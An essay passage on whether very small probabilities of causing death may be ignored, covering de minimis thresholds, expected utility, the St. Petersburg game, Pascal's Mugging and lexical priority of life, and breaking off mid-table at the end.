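# Can a Chance of Death Be Too Small to Matter? Negligibility Thresholds in Ethics

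## What it means to say that a chance of death carries no weight

Almost everything people do puts somebody at some small risk of death. A woman who drives across town to return a library book might give a particular pedestrian a one in a billion chance of dying under her car. Some philosophers hold that, in deciding whether to make the trip, she may treat a probability that small as if it were zero, and others hold that she must. The probability below which this treatment applies is a negligibility threshold, or t for short. Decision theorists call such views probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician who first proposed it. Risk analysts use the term de minimis principle, which *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) states as the claim that people can ignore sufficiently small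 risks. A version of the question also arises in theories of rights. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate the victim's rights, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks nobody has found a good answer.

### Four claims about a one in a billion chance

Someone who dismisses the pedestrian's risk of death could mean that there is no risk, that the risk is real but counts for nothing in the decision, that it counts a little but the errand outweighs it, or that it is not worth thinking about. People easily confuse these claims because all four lead to the same trip to the library. The dispute about thresholds concerns only the second claim, that a positive chance of death counts for nothing.

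Whether the probability is zero depends on the evidence. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers the proposal that people should escape certain puzzles by assigning zero to the troublesome possibilities, and finds it ad hoc because probabilities should reflect the evidence, not the convenience of the person acting on them. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever anyone learns, whereas a small probability that someone has decided to disregard can still rise. The pedestrian's one-in-a-billion chance could rise above t if the driver noticed that her brakes were soft.

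To ignore a risk, in the sense at issue, is to leave it out of the deliberation before any weighing starts. Judging that the errand outweighs the risk is different, because it requires weighing the risk, and the risk need not be small. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) gives the example of a medicine whose side effects are very likely but whose expected benefit is large enough to justify taking it. A patient who takes it has weighed the risk and accepted it.

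Ignoring a small chance of death to save effort is also different from holding that it carries no weight. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, a study of American risk regulation, argues that an ideal decision-maker who could calculate instantly and effortlessly would have no use for a cutoff. Real officials have limited time and might use a cutoff as a rule of thumb, though Adler adds that nobody has worked out how to tell the justified rules of thumb from the unjustified ones. Hansson describes how people provisionally round uncertain beliefs up to full beliefs, then return to probabilities when the stakes change. A man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, yet object when somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He would have no grounds to object if the remaining chance that it is loaded carried no weight.

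When people talk about small risks, they seldom make clear which claim they are making. Hansson writes that most people would agree that a hazard that statistically kills one person in a billion is "not an issue of high priority". It could be a low priority because such deaths count for nothing, because other things outweigh them, or because attention is scarce.

These readings differ when avoiding the risk requires no sacrifice. Suppose the driver can choose between two equally quick and pleasant routes, only one of which passes the pedestrian. She has a reason to take the other route if the risk counts a little, but not if it counts for nothing, unless her view lets negligible risks break ties, as some versions do. If the risk was merely not worth thinking about, she can no longer ignore it for that reason once a passenger has mentioned it, because she has already thought about it.

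In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) points out that an agent who gives a possibility no weight at all also becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse.

### Prospects, states and expected utility

A few standard terms make this more exact. A *state* is a way the world might be, outside the chooser's control, that together with the chosen option fixes what happens. What happens is the *outcome*. A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is, and the *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

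EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that option A might produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

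The driver's choice has the same structure. Suppose she could walk instead, which is slower and endangers nobody. Let the convenience of driving be worth 1 and a death minus 10,000,000, figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Option | State: the car would hit the pedestrian (1 in 1,000,000,000) | State: it would not (all the rest) | Expected utility | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
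| Drive | Quick errand, one death: 1 − 10,000,000 | Quick errand: 1 | 0.99 | 0.000000001 |
| Walk | Slow errand: 0 | Slow errand: 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk to the pedestrian lowers the value of driving by 0.01, so it counts, but the convenience outweighs it. If the threshold t is one in a hundred million, the risk falls below t and is ignored. On the simplest version that Kosonen describes, the driver then reasons as though the remaining possibilities were the only ones. This makes driving worth exactly 1 instead of 0.99, and she drives in both cases.

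The two methods give different answers when the stakes are higher. Suppose that her car would, with the same one in a billion probability, set off a pile-up that killed a thousand people. The possible loss is now 10,000,000,000, which lowers the value of driving by 10, to minus 9. By expected utility she should walk. With t at one in a hundred million she should still drive, even if the pile-up would kill a million people. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes the proposal as discounting very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities involved".

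The last column of the table gives *expected deaths*, which is the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of being killed. This average predicts the actual toll better when there are more chances for luck to even out. Hansson imagines a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many journeys, about a hundred more people will die if seat belts are optional. He contrasts this with a single choice between a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people and a 0.1 chance of killing one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know beforehand which option will kill fewer people.

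### What a threshold has to specify

Buffon suggested a value for t of one in ten thousand in the eighteenth century, and Bradley Monton has more recently suggested one in two quadrillion. Such a number means little unless the person proposing it also says what it is a threshold for.

A threshold t could require people to ignore chances of death below it, or merely permit them to. Kosonen reports that Monton argues for the requirement and Nicholas Smith only for the permission. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* builds the permission into its definition of a de minimis risk, which is one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it. A cautious driver who walks instead of driving, purely for the pedestrian's sake, makes a mistake under the requirement but not under the permission.

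It also has to be clear whose risk the threshold applies to. American regulators often assess the risk to one individual, chosen by exposure. In Adler's examples, the Environmental Protection Agency looks at the person most exposed to a carcinogenic air pollutant, while the Food and Drug Administration looks at the consumer who eats more of an additive than 90% of people do. A regulator could instead assess the chance that anybody at all will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that these approaches can give different results, because a risk may look negligible in each of many localities even though someone in their combined population will almost certainly die.

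Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on the period over which it is measured. Adler cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety goal that translates, for an average person living near a reactor, into a 1 in 2 million annual risk of prompt death in an accident. Over seventy years at the same address, that comes to roughly 1 in 29,000. With a threshold of one in a million, the risk from the same reactor would be negligible when measured over a year but not over a lifetime.

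A similar question arises for acts and courses of action. One drive to the library carries a one in a billion risk, and a thousand such drives carry about one in a million. The threshold t could apply to each trip or to the whole habit, and its definition has to specify which, since the driver could describe what she is doing either way. Kosonen's versions also differ over whether to ignore improbable outcomes or improbable states, and what falls below t can then depend on how finely one divides the possibilities.

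A test of whether a risk is negligible could use different probabilities. Adler imagines a man named Jim whose chance of getting cancer is 0.01 without a certain toxin and 0.0101 with it. The simple probability that Jim gets cancer is about one in a hundred, which hardly anyone would call negligible. The increment due to the toxin is one in ten thousand. The test could also use a third quantity, the probability that the toxin itself causes his death.

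Some writers put the limit elsewhere. Lundgren and Stefánsson note that Martin Peterson sets it on probability alone, regardless of severity, while Joseph Fiksel sets it on expected value, which is probability multiplied by how bad the result would be. Under a limit like Fiksel's, the driver could ignore her one in a billion chance of killing one person but have to consider the same chance of killing a thousand. Strict probability discounting does not allow her to treat the two differently.

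Finally, a threshold needs a rule for what happens beneath it. In some of the procedures that Adler surveys, an official who finds a risk below the cutoff permits the activity. In others, she does a full analysis but leaves out only the improbable outcome. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) defines the principle broadly enough to include treating trivial risks in a categorically different way without ignoring them. The strict claim that a chance below t has no weight is narrower than most regulatory practice.

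### One person's risk and the chance that somebody dies

Per-person risk is the probability that a given individual is killed. The probability that at least one person is killed can be far larger. The two need separate names because a threshold may apply to either.

If a contaminant gives each of a city's one million residents a one in a million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1. This number is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the residents' risks are connected. The chance of at least one death does depend on that.

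Each resident survives with probability 0.999999. If the risks are independent, the probability that all million survive is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so there is about a 63% chance that somebody dies. The average is still one death, because the 26% chance of two or more deaths balances the 37% chance of none. The remaining 37% is the chance of exactly one death.

Suppose instead that the contaminant is in a single bottle of water, which is certain to kill exactly one resident, with everyone equally likely to get it. Each person's risk is still one in a million and expected deaths are still one, but somebody is now certain to die. Or suppose the danger is a dam that has a one in a million chance of bursting and drowning the whole city. Each person's risk and expected deaths are again unchanged, but the chance that anybody dies falls to one in a million. A resident who knew only her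 own risk could not tell which of these cities she lived in. If t is one in a hundred thousand, her own risk is negligible in every case, but the chance that somebody dies is negligible only in the case of the dam.

If a product exposed each of eight billion people to the driver's one-in-a-billion risk, the expected number of deaths would be eight. If the risks were also independent, at least one person would almost certainly die.

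Even without a threshold, it is unclear which quantity should guide a decision. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would face a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 0.001 risk of death. Sending in the repairman minimizes expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for venting the gas. Yet his risk would be 900 times that of any neighbor, and Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to impose it because of fairness and the repairman's rights.

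### Dominance and ex ante Pareto

Much of the argument over thresholds depends on three principles about when one option is better than another. Two concern dominance, and Kosonen finds both very plausible.

*Statewise dominance* is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. Suppose two bets depend on the same coin flip. Both pay $10 on heads, but on tails one pays $5 and the other pays nothing. We can tell that the bet that pays $5 on tails is better without knowing the odds.

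*Stochastic dominance* is the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The better option can still do worse in some states. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $11 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays $10 on tails and nothing on heads. Each bet does better on one outcome, so neither dominates statewise. But both give a 50% chance of at least $10, and only the first gives any chance of $11, so the first is better by stochastic dominance.

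*Ex ante Pareto* is the principle that an option is better if it is a better prospect for each person, judged before the outcome is known. Kosonen's formulation requires only that the option be at least as good a prospect for everyone and better for some. Suppose a town can install a new water filter that lowers every resident's chance of illness and costs them nothing. By ex ante Pareto, installing it is the better choice. A resident may, by bad luck, fall ill with the new filter when she would have stayed well with the old one, but this does not count against the choice, because the new filter was the better prospect for her when the town made it.

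## The argument from tiny chances of enormous stakes

The case for ignoring small probabilities began with a gambling puzzle. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it takes two flips, $8 if it takes three, and $2^n if it takes n. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected value:

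½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected payout of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play. Yet three players in four will win $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version, played with a die, in a 1713 letter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Kosonen quotes Nicolaus as agreeing with Cramer that "no person of good sense" would give even 20 coins for a turn.

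Cramer thought the mistake lay in counting coins instead of what people can do with them. He wrote that twenty million coins would please him no more than ten million. He also showed that the game can have a modest value even if extra money always helps a little. For someone to whom money is worth its square root, the game is worth about 2.9 units. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a similar answer in 1738. This answer works for money but not in general, because the prizes can grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking value of each coin. In the modern version, the nth prize is worth 2^n units of utility, whatever it consists of. Replying that no bank could pay doesn't help much either, because the expected utility is still infinite if the player gives any positive probability to the bank's being able to pay.

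Nicolaus himself answered that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Suppose the threshold t is one in a million. The chance that the game lasts exactly twenty flips is 1 in 1,048,576, which is below t, so the player ignores that prize and every larger one. Each of the nineteen remaining prizes adds a dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth about $19.

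Pascal's Mugging raises the same difficulty with only two possible outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the case in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks his victim for a little money and promises in return to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If she thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him has an expected return of a thousand happy days. If she thinks the chance is lower, he can promise more days.

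One reply, which Peter Baumann has defended, is that the victim's skepticism should grow faster than the mugger's promises. Robin Hanson has suggested a reason for this in cases where the mugger claims power over a great many people. Very few individuals could have such power, so the claim becomes less credible as the number of people rises. But Kosonen's mugger offers only to lengthen the victim's own life, so Hanson's reason is weaker in that case.

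The name comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that any positive chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. A finite reward can have the same effect. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that the Wager has a finite audience, so someone in it assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else too.

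### Monton's argument

Bradley Monton draws a general lesson from these cases in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). His argument has four steps:

1. In the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging, people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door", and needlessly so.
2. People should not follow a rule that does this to them.
3. So they should not maximize expected utility.
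4. Instead, they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities at stake.

The prediction of ruin holds only if utility has no ceiling, or a very high one. Otherwise the mugger would run out of larger rewards to promise. The word "needlessly" is more contentious. Kosonen writes a dialogue in which Satan offers a character named Pascal a gamble on humanity's behalf. If Pascal loses, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The chance of ever winning is unimaginably small, but the prize is large enough to make up for it. Pascal accepts, loses, and says he made the right choice given the information he had. He thinks the suffering was not needless, because the gamble gave humanity a chance of something enormously good.

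It is not always a mistake to do something that will almost certainly leave one worse off. A household that insures against fire for forty years will probably never make a claim, yet nobody thinks the premiums foolish. Monton must also judge that chances as small as the mugger's are not worth paying for, however large the promised payoff. Many people share that judgment, but someone who doubted Monton's conclusion would probably doubt the judgment too.

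Monton's argument is more effective against one common defense of expected utility, which is that maximizing it will almost certainly produce the best results over many choices. Kosonen observes that, by the same reasoning, Pascal must refuse Satan's offers, because a policy of refusing them is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. Anyone who maximizes expected utility for its long-run results therefore has a reason to stop doing so when the chances are this small. This point does not affect defenses that derive expected utility from axioms about rational preference, such as transitivity.

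The first three steps do not sufficiently support the last. If maximizing expected utility goes wrong in these cases, the problem could be how it treats small probabilities, but it could also be the assumption that value has no upper limit.

### Nicholas Smith's permission

Nicholas Smith reached a weaker claim by way of a different game. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), introduced the Pasadena game, in which a player again flips a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips, n, she wins 2^n/n units of utility. If it takes an even number, she loses 2^n/n. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

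1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, when the terms are added in this order. Another order gives half that, and other orders can make the sum approach any number or grow without limit in either direction. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping them, and picking them up in a different order, which seems to change the game's expected utility without changing the game. The Pasadena game has no expected utility, unlike the St. Petersburg game, which has an absurd one.

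Ignoring improbable outcomes removes the difficulty, because a finite sum is the same in any order. If the threshold t is one in a million, nineteen terms remain, and they add up to about 0.72.

Smith's principle is that for any lottery in any decision, there is some positive probability ε such that the agent need not consider outcomes less probable than ε. ε may differ between lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that no practical norm can require infinite precision. For example, a cook who is off by a few grains has still followed a recipe that calls for 200 grams of flour. Decision theory already has a norm of ignoring outcomes whose probability is zero. Smith argues that this norm must have some tolerance too, so a person who ignores outcomes with probabilities close enough to zero has also complied with it.

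Hájek replied in *Unexpected Expectations* (2014). He regards Smith's solution as a revision of orthodox decision theory, and his criticism covers its use of small probabilities, the place of idealization in decision theory, and the idea that practical norms have tolerances. Idealization is a particular problem for Smith. A cook needs some leeway because kitchen scales are imperfect, but decision theory is usually a theory of ideally rational agents. In a coin game, even an ordinary player can work out every probability exactly, so it is not obvious why a norm should allow any imprecision there.

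Smith's principle also falls short of what Monton wants, because it only permits people to ignore tiny chances. The encyclopedia's entry points out that someone could accept the principle, decline to use it, and pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without being irrational by its standard. To rule that out, Smith would have to show that precision is forbidden, but he argues only that it is not required. Yoaav Isaacs adds that, together with another principle Smith accepts, the permission leads agents to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

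### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show why every answer to these puzzles has a drawback. They imagine that God has given a woman on her deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. If she accepts, he offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on.

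| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | About 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | About 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the years by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting them. But if she accepts all 50,000, she gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die.

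Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any finite good and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite good is better than having the smaller good for sure. Other writers call this fanaticism. A theory is *timid* if there is some payoff and some probability at which even a slight fall in the probability outweighs, or at least cancels, any finite increase in the payoff. If a theory is not timid, then at each step some increase in the payoff is large enough to make the trade worthwhile, so each ticket is better than the one before. If betterness is also transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless. A theory can avoid being either timid or reckless only by giving up transitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined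 to do.

Probability discounting is an odd form of timidity. Suppose the dying woman has a threshold of one in a million and sees no limit to the value of happy years. She should accept the first 13,808 trades, which leave her with barely more than a one in a million chance of surviving the night, but refuse the next, which offers ten times as many years for a chance 0.1% smaller. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint in general terms, arguing that a long-shot bet with odds just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one with odds just below it.

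This is awkward for Monton, who objected to maximizing expected utility because it leads people to their deaths for almost nothing. The same will almost certainly happen to the woman who discounts. She could stop sooner with a higher threshold, but to keep even a one in a hundred chance of living, she would need to ignore every probability below one in a hundred, including many that people rightly take seriously.

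### What the rival answers cost

Someone who puts an upper limit on utility also escapes recklessness. At some point the ticket is already worth nearly as much as anything could be, so ten times as many years would add almost nothing. One advantage of bounded utility is that it is orthodox. Kosonen notes that standard sets of axioms for expected utility imply it. Its consequences in ethics are harder to accept. Suppose the value of ten billion years of happy life is close to the limit, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. With bounded utility, the first bet can be better, because the extra hour of misery outweighs the extra happy years.

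A limit on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies, lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. Kosonen also shows that a bounded theory conflicts with ex ante Pareto if it judges populations by their total well-being, because it will sometimes favor a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

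The remaining answer is to accept fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an article on utilitarianism.net, gives the example that, however good a utopia may be, a tiny chance of some sufficiently better one is preferable to having the first for certain. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by deriving it from principles that look much less alarming. The following argument, which Kosonen sets out, resembles one of his.

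Suppose the choice is between creating one happy life for certain and a 2% chance of creating 99. On a distant planet that neither option affects, there is a 2% chance that no happy lives will exist and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. The gamble pays off exactly when the distant planet has none. Counting both places, the safe option gives a 2% chance of one happy life and a 1% chance of each number from 2 to 99. The gamble gives a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98 and a 2% chance of 99. Choosing the gamble therefore moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better overall by stochastic dominance. If the distant planet is irrelevant to the choice, the gamble is also better when the planet is left out. Preferring a 2% chance is not fanatical, but the same construction works for any probability, however small, if the prize is large enough.

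But fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem just as plausible. A fanatic can construct a version of the St. Petersburg game, with ever larger prizes at ever longer odds, that she must rank above every prize it could yield. She would then be disappointed by any result, and would know this beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that she must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to the certainty of any finite good.

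So each of these answers conflicts with something nearly everyone believes about simple cases. Discounting small probabilities is a serious option, but the puzzles alone do not show that it is the best answer.

### From vast gains to small chances of killing someone

The driver who puts a pedestrian at a one in a billion risk of death is in a different position from the mugger's victim. She might cause one death, which is terrible but finite, and nobody is offering to raise the stakes. As the earlier figures showed, she can count the risk in full and still drive. Maximizing expected utility does not leave her poor or close to death, or even make her give up a minor errand. The first step of Monton's argument is therefore false in her case, and her case gives no reason to adopt the remedy.

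The devil's sequence cannot arise here either. Each of his trades makes up for a lower probability with a larger payoff, and the stakes cannot grow if the worst possible outcome is one pedestrian's death. The driver can hold that a one in a billion chance of killing someone matters a billionth as much as certainly killing someone, and no series of reasonable-looking choices will lead her from that view to anything absurd.

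A defender of thresholds could answer that a rule about probability has to be general. Monton's rule applies whatever the utilities, so if the argument about muggers establishes it, the rule covers pedestrians as well. This answer has some merit. It would be strange to ignore a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that a mugger will kill a trillion people but give weight to an equal chance of killing one, because that would treat the larger harm as less important than the smaller.

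But someone who wants to refuse the mugger without ignoring the risk to the pedestrian can set a limit on how bad any outcome can count as being. The mugger's threat then counts for at least as much as an equal chance of one death, but not for a trillion times as much. Such a limit has the problems already described. It also has the reverse of the problem with the coin bets, since a vast amount of additional suffering hardly matters close to the limit. A single death, however, is nowhere near the limit, so the driver's one in a billion risk keeps essentially its full weight. The argument from vast stakes therefore gives no reason to prefer a threshold to a limit when one life is at stake, and a threshold would mean ignoring a risk that did not cause the problem.

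Even if the rule is general, the puzzles require only a very low threshold. At Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, the St. Petersburg game is worth only $50. The risk to the pedestrian is two million times greater than that threshold, so someone who applied Monton's rule to every decision would still have to count the danger of driving to the library.

Smith's argument carries over more easily, because it does not depend on large stakes. If every practical norm has some tolerance, so does the norm for how the driver treats the risk of killing someone. But his principle guarantees only that each decision has some positive threshold, and the driver's could be as low as one in 10^30. To show that she may ignore a one in a billion chance, a defender of Smith would need to say how wide the tolerance is when another person's life is at stake. For a recipe, the tolerance depends on how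 much error would spoil the cake. It is harder to say what would set the tolerance here, especially since the driver would benefit from a wide one while someone else bore the risk of death.

Discounting also affects behavior differently in the two kinds of case. It makes the mugger's victim more careful, since she keeps her money instead of spending it on a fantasy. In cases like the driver's, it can only remove a reason for care. Monton's complaint about expected utility concerns people who ruin themselves for a remote possibility, and a pedestrian has no such complaint about a driver who takes her risk into account.

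Beckstead and Thomas stress that these puzzles arise in morality as well as in selfish choices, for instance when the payoff is a number of lives saved, and they formulate negative versions for harms. Someone who is negatively reckless would rather accept a thousand years of suffering for certain than a one in a trillion chance of some much longer period of suffering. In the case of killing, such a person would let one stranger die for certain to avoid a tiny chance that some astronomically large number of people die. Monton's worry does apply here, because a remote possibility determines the decision and the stranger will almost certainly have died for nothing.

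That requires far more potential victims than there are people alive. If a mugger threatened all eight billion people, and the chance that he could carry out the threat were one in a quadrillion, the expected number of deaths would be 0.000008. A person who counts every life equally can therefore still refuse to let a stranger die to appease him. The calculation changes if the loss includes everyone who might live in the future, since their number has no obvious limit.

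## The argument from everyday conduct and from duties not to kill

A case for thresholds can also start from ordinary decisions in which the worst likely result is a single death. Martin Smith describes finding that he is missing an ingredient while cooking and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He might consider the time and effort, whether he could manage without the ingredient, and whether the shops will have it. He probably wouldn't consider that he might kill someone on the way. He knows this could happen but thinks the risk is too small to factor into the decision, and hardly anyone would think worse of him for that.

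### From leaving a risk out to giving it no weight

Smith uses the drive to introduce the idea of a negligible risk, not as a proof that such risks exist. But it suggests an argument with four steps:

1. Decent, reasonable people decide whether to make a short drive without considering the chance that they will kill someone.
2. They make no mistake in leaving it out.
3. If the chance had any weight, leaving it out would be a mistake.
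4. So the chance has no weight.

The third step is doubtful. People can safely ignore something that has weight if they already know it couldn't change their decision. A couple buying a house don't think about the price of the stamp on the contract, though the stamp costs money.

The risk of the drive can be compared to the stamp. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) supposes that a short drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. Adler, in an example about pollution, values each death at $6 million, which would put the risk of the drive at six cents. If killing someone were ten times worse than that figure implies, the risk would come to sixty cents, and most trips are worth more than that to the person making them. A driver who gave the risk its full weight would therefore nearly always go anyway, and calculating it before each trip would waste her time.

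Both explanations predict that decent people will drive to the shops, so the evidence has to come from cases where they differ, such as how carefully people drive. Suppose the threshold t is one in 50 million, and that looking carefully at each junction lowers the risk of the trip from one in 60 million to one in 100 million. Both risks are below t. If such risks had no weight, other people's lives would give the driver no reason to look. But decent drivers do look, and anyone who takes their conduct as a guide to what matters should count this too.

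Barrington imagines a clinician who may ignore risks below one in 500,000. One in 100 million doses of her vaccine is defective and will kill the patient. She mixes a chemical into one dose, which turns it pink and makes it a hundred times more likely to be deadly. Its risk is now one in a million, still below the threshold. If she ignores both risks, she has no reason to throw the pink dose away and use a clear one. Barrington thinks it is obvious that she should.

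Adler uses a case about a polluter to argue that benefits, not low probabilities, justify everyday risks. The polluter releases a chemical that harms only people with a mutation so rare that each person's chance of having it is below the threshold, t. One form of the chemical kills carriers early. Another also kills them early but greatly improves their health until then. A carrier breathes the chemical and dies. If there is a threshold, the polluter has done nothing wrong, whichever form he released. Adler thinks that people who want to allow for the benefits of risky acts should at least condemn him for releasing the form that benefits nobody. On this view, people may drive to the shops because the trip does some good, and a small risk needs little good to justify it.

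Some writers appeal instead to the fact that drivers impose similar risks on one another. The level of risk that neighbors already share would serve as a threshold set by society. Adler replies that a pedestrian is compensated by what she gains from living where people can drive, not by her neighbors' danger. Sharing a risk equally would not justify it if the practice that caused it did nobody any good.

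Another case is awkward for both explanations. Smith imagines loading one bullet into one of a great many revolvers, choosing a revolver at random, spinning the cylinder, pointing the gun at an innocent person and pulling the trigger. With enough revolvers, the chance of killing the person is lower than the chance of killing someone on a short drive. Smith would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, but he would not put anyone through this lottery to get them. If a low probability were enough to make a possible death negligible, he could ignore the possible death in the lottery too.

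But weighing the risk against the benefit doesn't explain his attitude either, because the lottery offers the same benefit at less risk, so expected utility favors it. Anyone who explains the drive by its benefits needs to add that it is wrong to set up a process with someone's death as one of its built-in results. Smith's own explanation is that a fatal crash would be abnormal, whereas landing on the loaded chamber is as normal as any other result.

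### Adler's case for a working rule

If people leave small risks out because considering them isn't worth the trouble, then a threshold is a way of saving effort. This fits Adler's view that an ideal decision-maker would have no use for one. Suppose she wants the best result for society. For any outcome O, such as a particular person's death, she can write the value of an action A as

V(A) = P(O) × V(A if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × V(A if O does not happen)

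As the probability of O falls, the first term gradually counts for less and the second for more, and the formula works the same way at every probability. If she dropped the first term whenever P(O) was below some cutoff, she would often get nearly the right answer, but in some possible choices she would pick the wrong action. Since calculating takes her no effort, she would gain nothing by dropping the term.

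Real officials cannot compare every complete possible history of the world. Adler points out that no human brain could store even one. A probability cutoff reduces the work. For instance, an official who ignores improbable theories of how a toxin causes cancer has fewer variables to measure and fewer cases to calculate.

But a cutoff is justified only if the work it saves is worth more than the mistakes it causes. Saving work is not enough, because flipping a coin or ignoring every cancer risk below one in ten would save even more. To check whether a cutoff meets this standard, the official would have to know what the full analysis would recommend, which she can learn only by carrying it out. Adler therefore thinks nobody can yet say which cutoffs are justified, although some probably are.

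If Adler is right, the proper cutoff depends on who is doing the calculating. An official with a faster computer should use a lower cutoff, even though the people exposed to the risk are in the same danger, so a cutoff of this kind cannot show that their danger doesn't matter.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) doubt that thresholds work even as aids for people with limited time and information. They argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including a person's certain death, or be impossible for ordinary people to use. The second problem would be especially damaging to Adler's suggestion, since his rule is meant to save labor and would not do so if it were too hard to apply.

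The first half of Adler's argument relies on expected utility, which he considers the best account of choice under uncertainty for people who judge actions by their consequences. This half therefore has little force against Monton, who rejects that account. Someone who believes in strict duties may also reject expected utility, and may need a threshold for reasons unrelated to effort.

### Why priority for life leads to paralysis

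Many people believe it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to prevent any number of mild headaches. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this obviously true, though Alastair Norcross has argued against it. Philosophers say that, on this view, life has *lexical priority* over headaches. As Smith defines the term, one moral requirement has lexical priority over another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second.

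The view that a death is worse than any number of headaches runs into a problem when an act only might kill someone. If every headache is equally bad, enough headaches add up to any finite amount of badness, so a death that is worse than any number of them must be infinitely bad. An infinite quantity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. An act with the slightest chance of killing someone is therefore worse than letting any number of people have headaches.

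This approach also has an absurd result when every option is risky. Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is infinitely bad, all three have the same expected utility, so the doctor may give any of them.

Ranking deaths first, without making them infinitely bad, solves the doctor's problem. Each outcome gets two numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches, so a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). We compare two options by their first numbers, and use the second only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters before their second. The doctor should then give the third drug, because its first number is closest to zero.

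However, this method forbids a short drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend. The drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, so its first number is −0.00000001. The first number for letting the friend have the headache is 0, which is higher. The first comparison therefore rules out the drive, and it would do so even if the drive spared a billion people a headache.

| Option | Death is infinitely bad | Deaths are ranked first | Deaths are ranked first, and t is one in 50 million |
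|---|---|---|---|
| Kill someone for certain | −∞ | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
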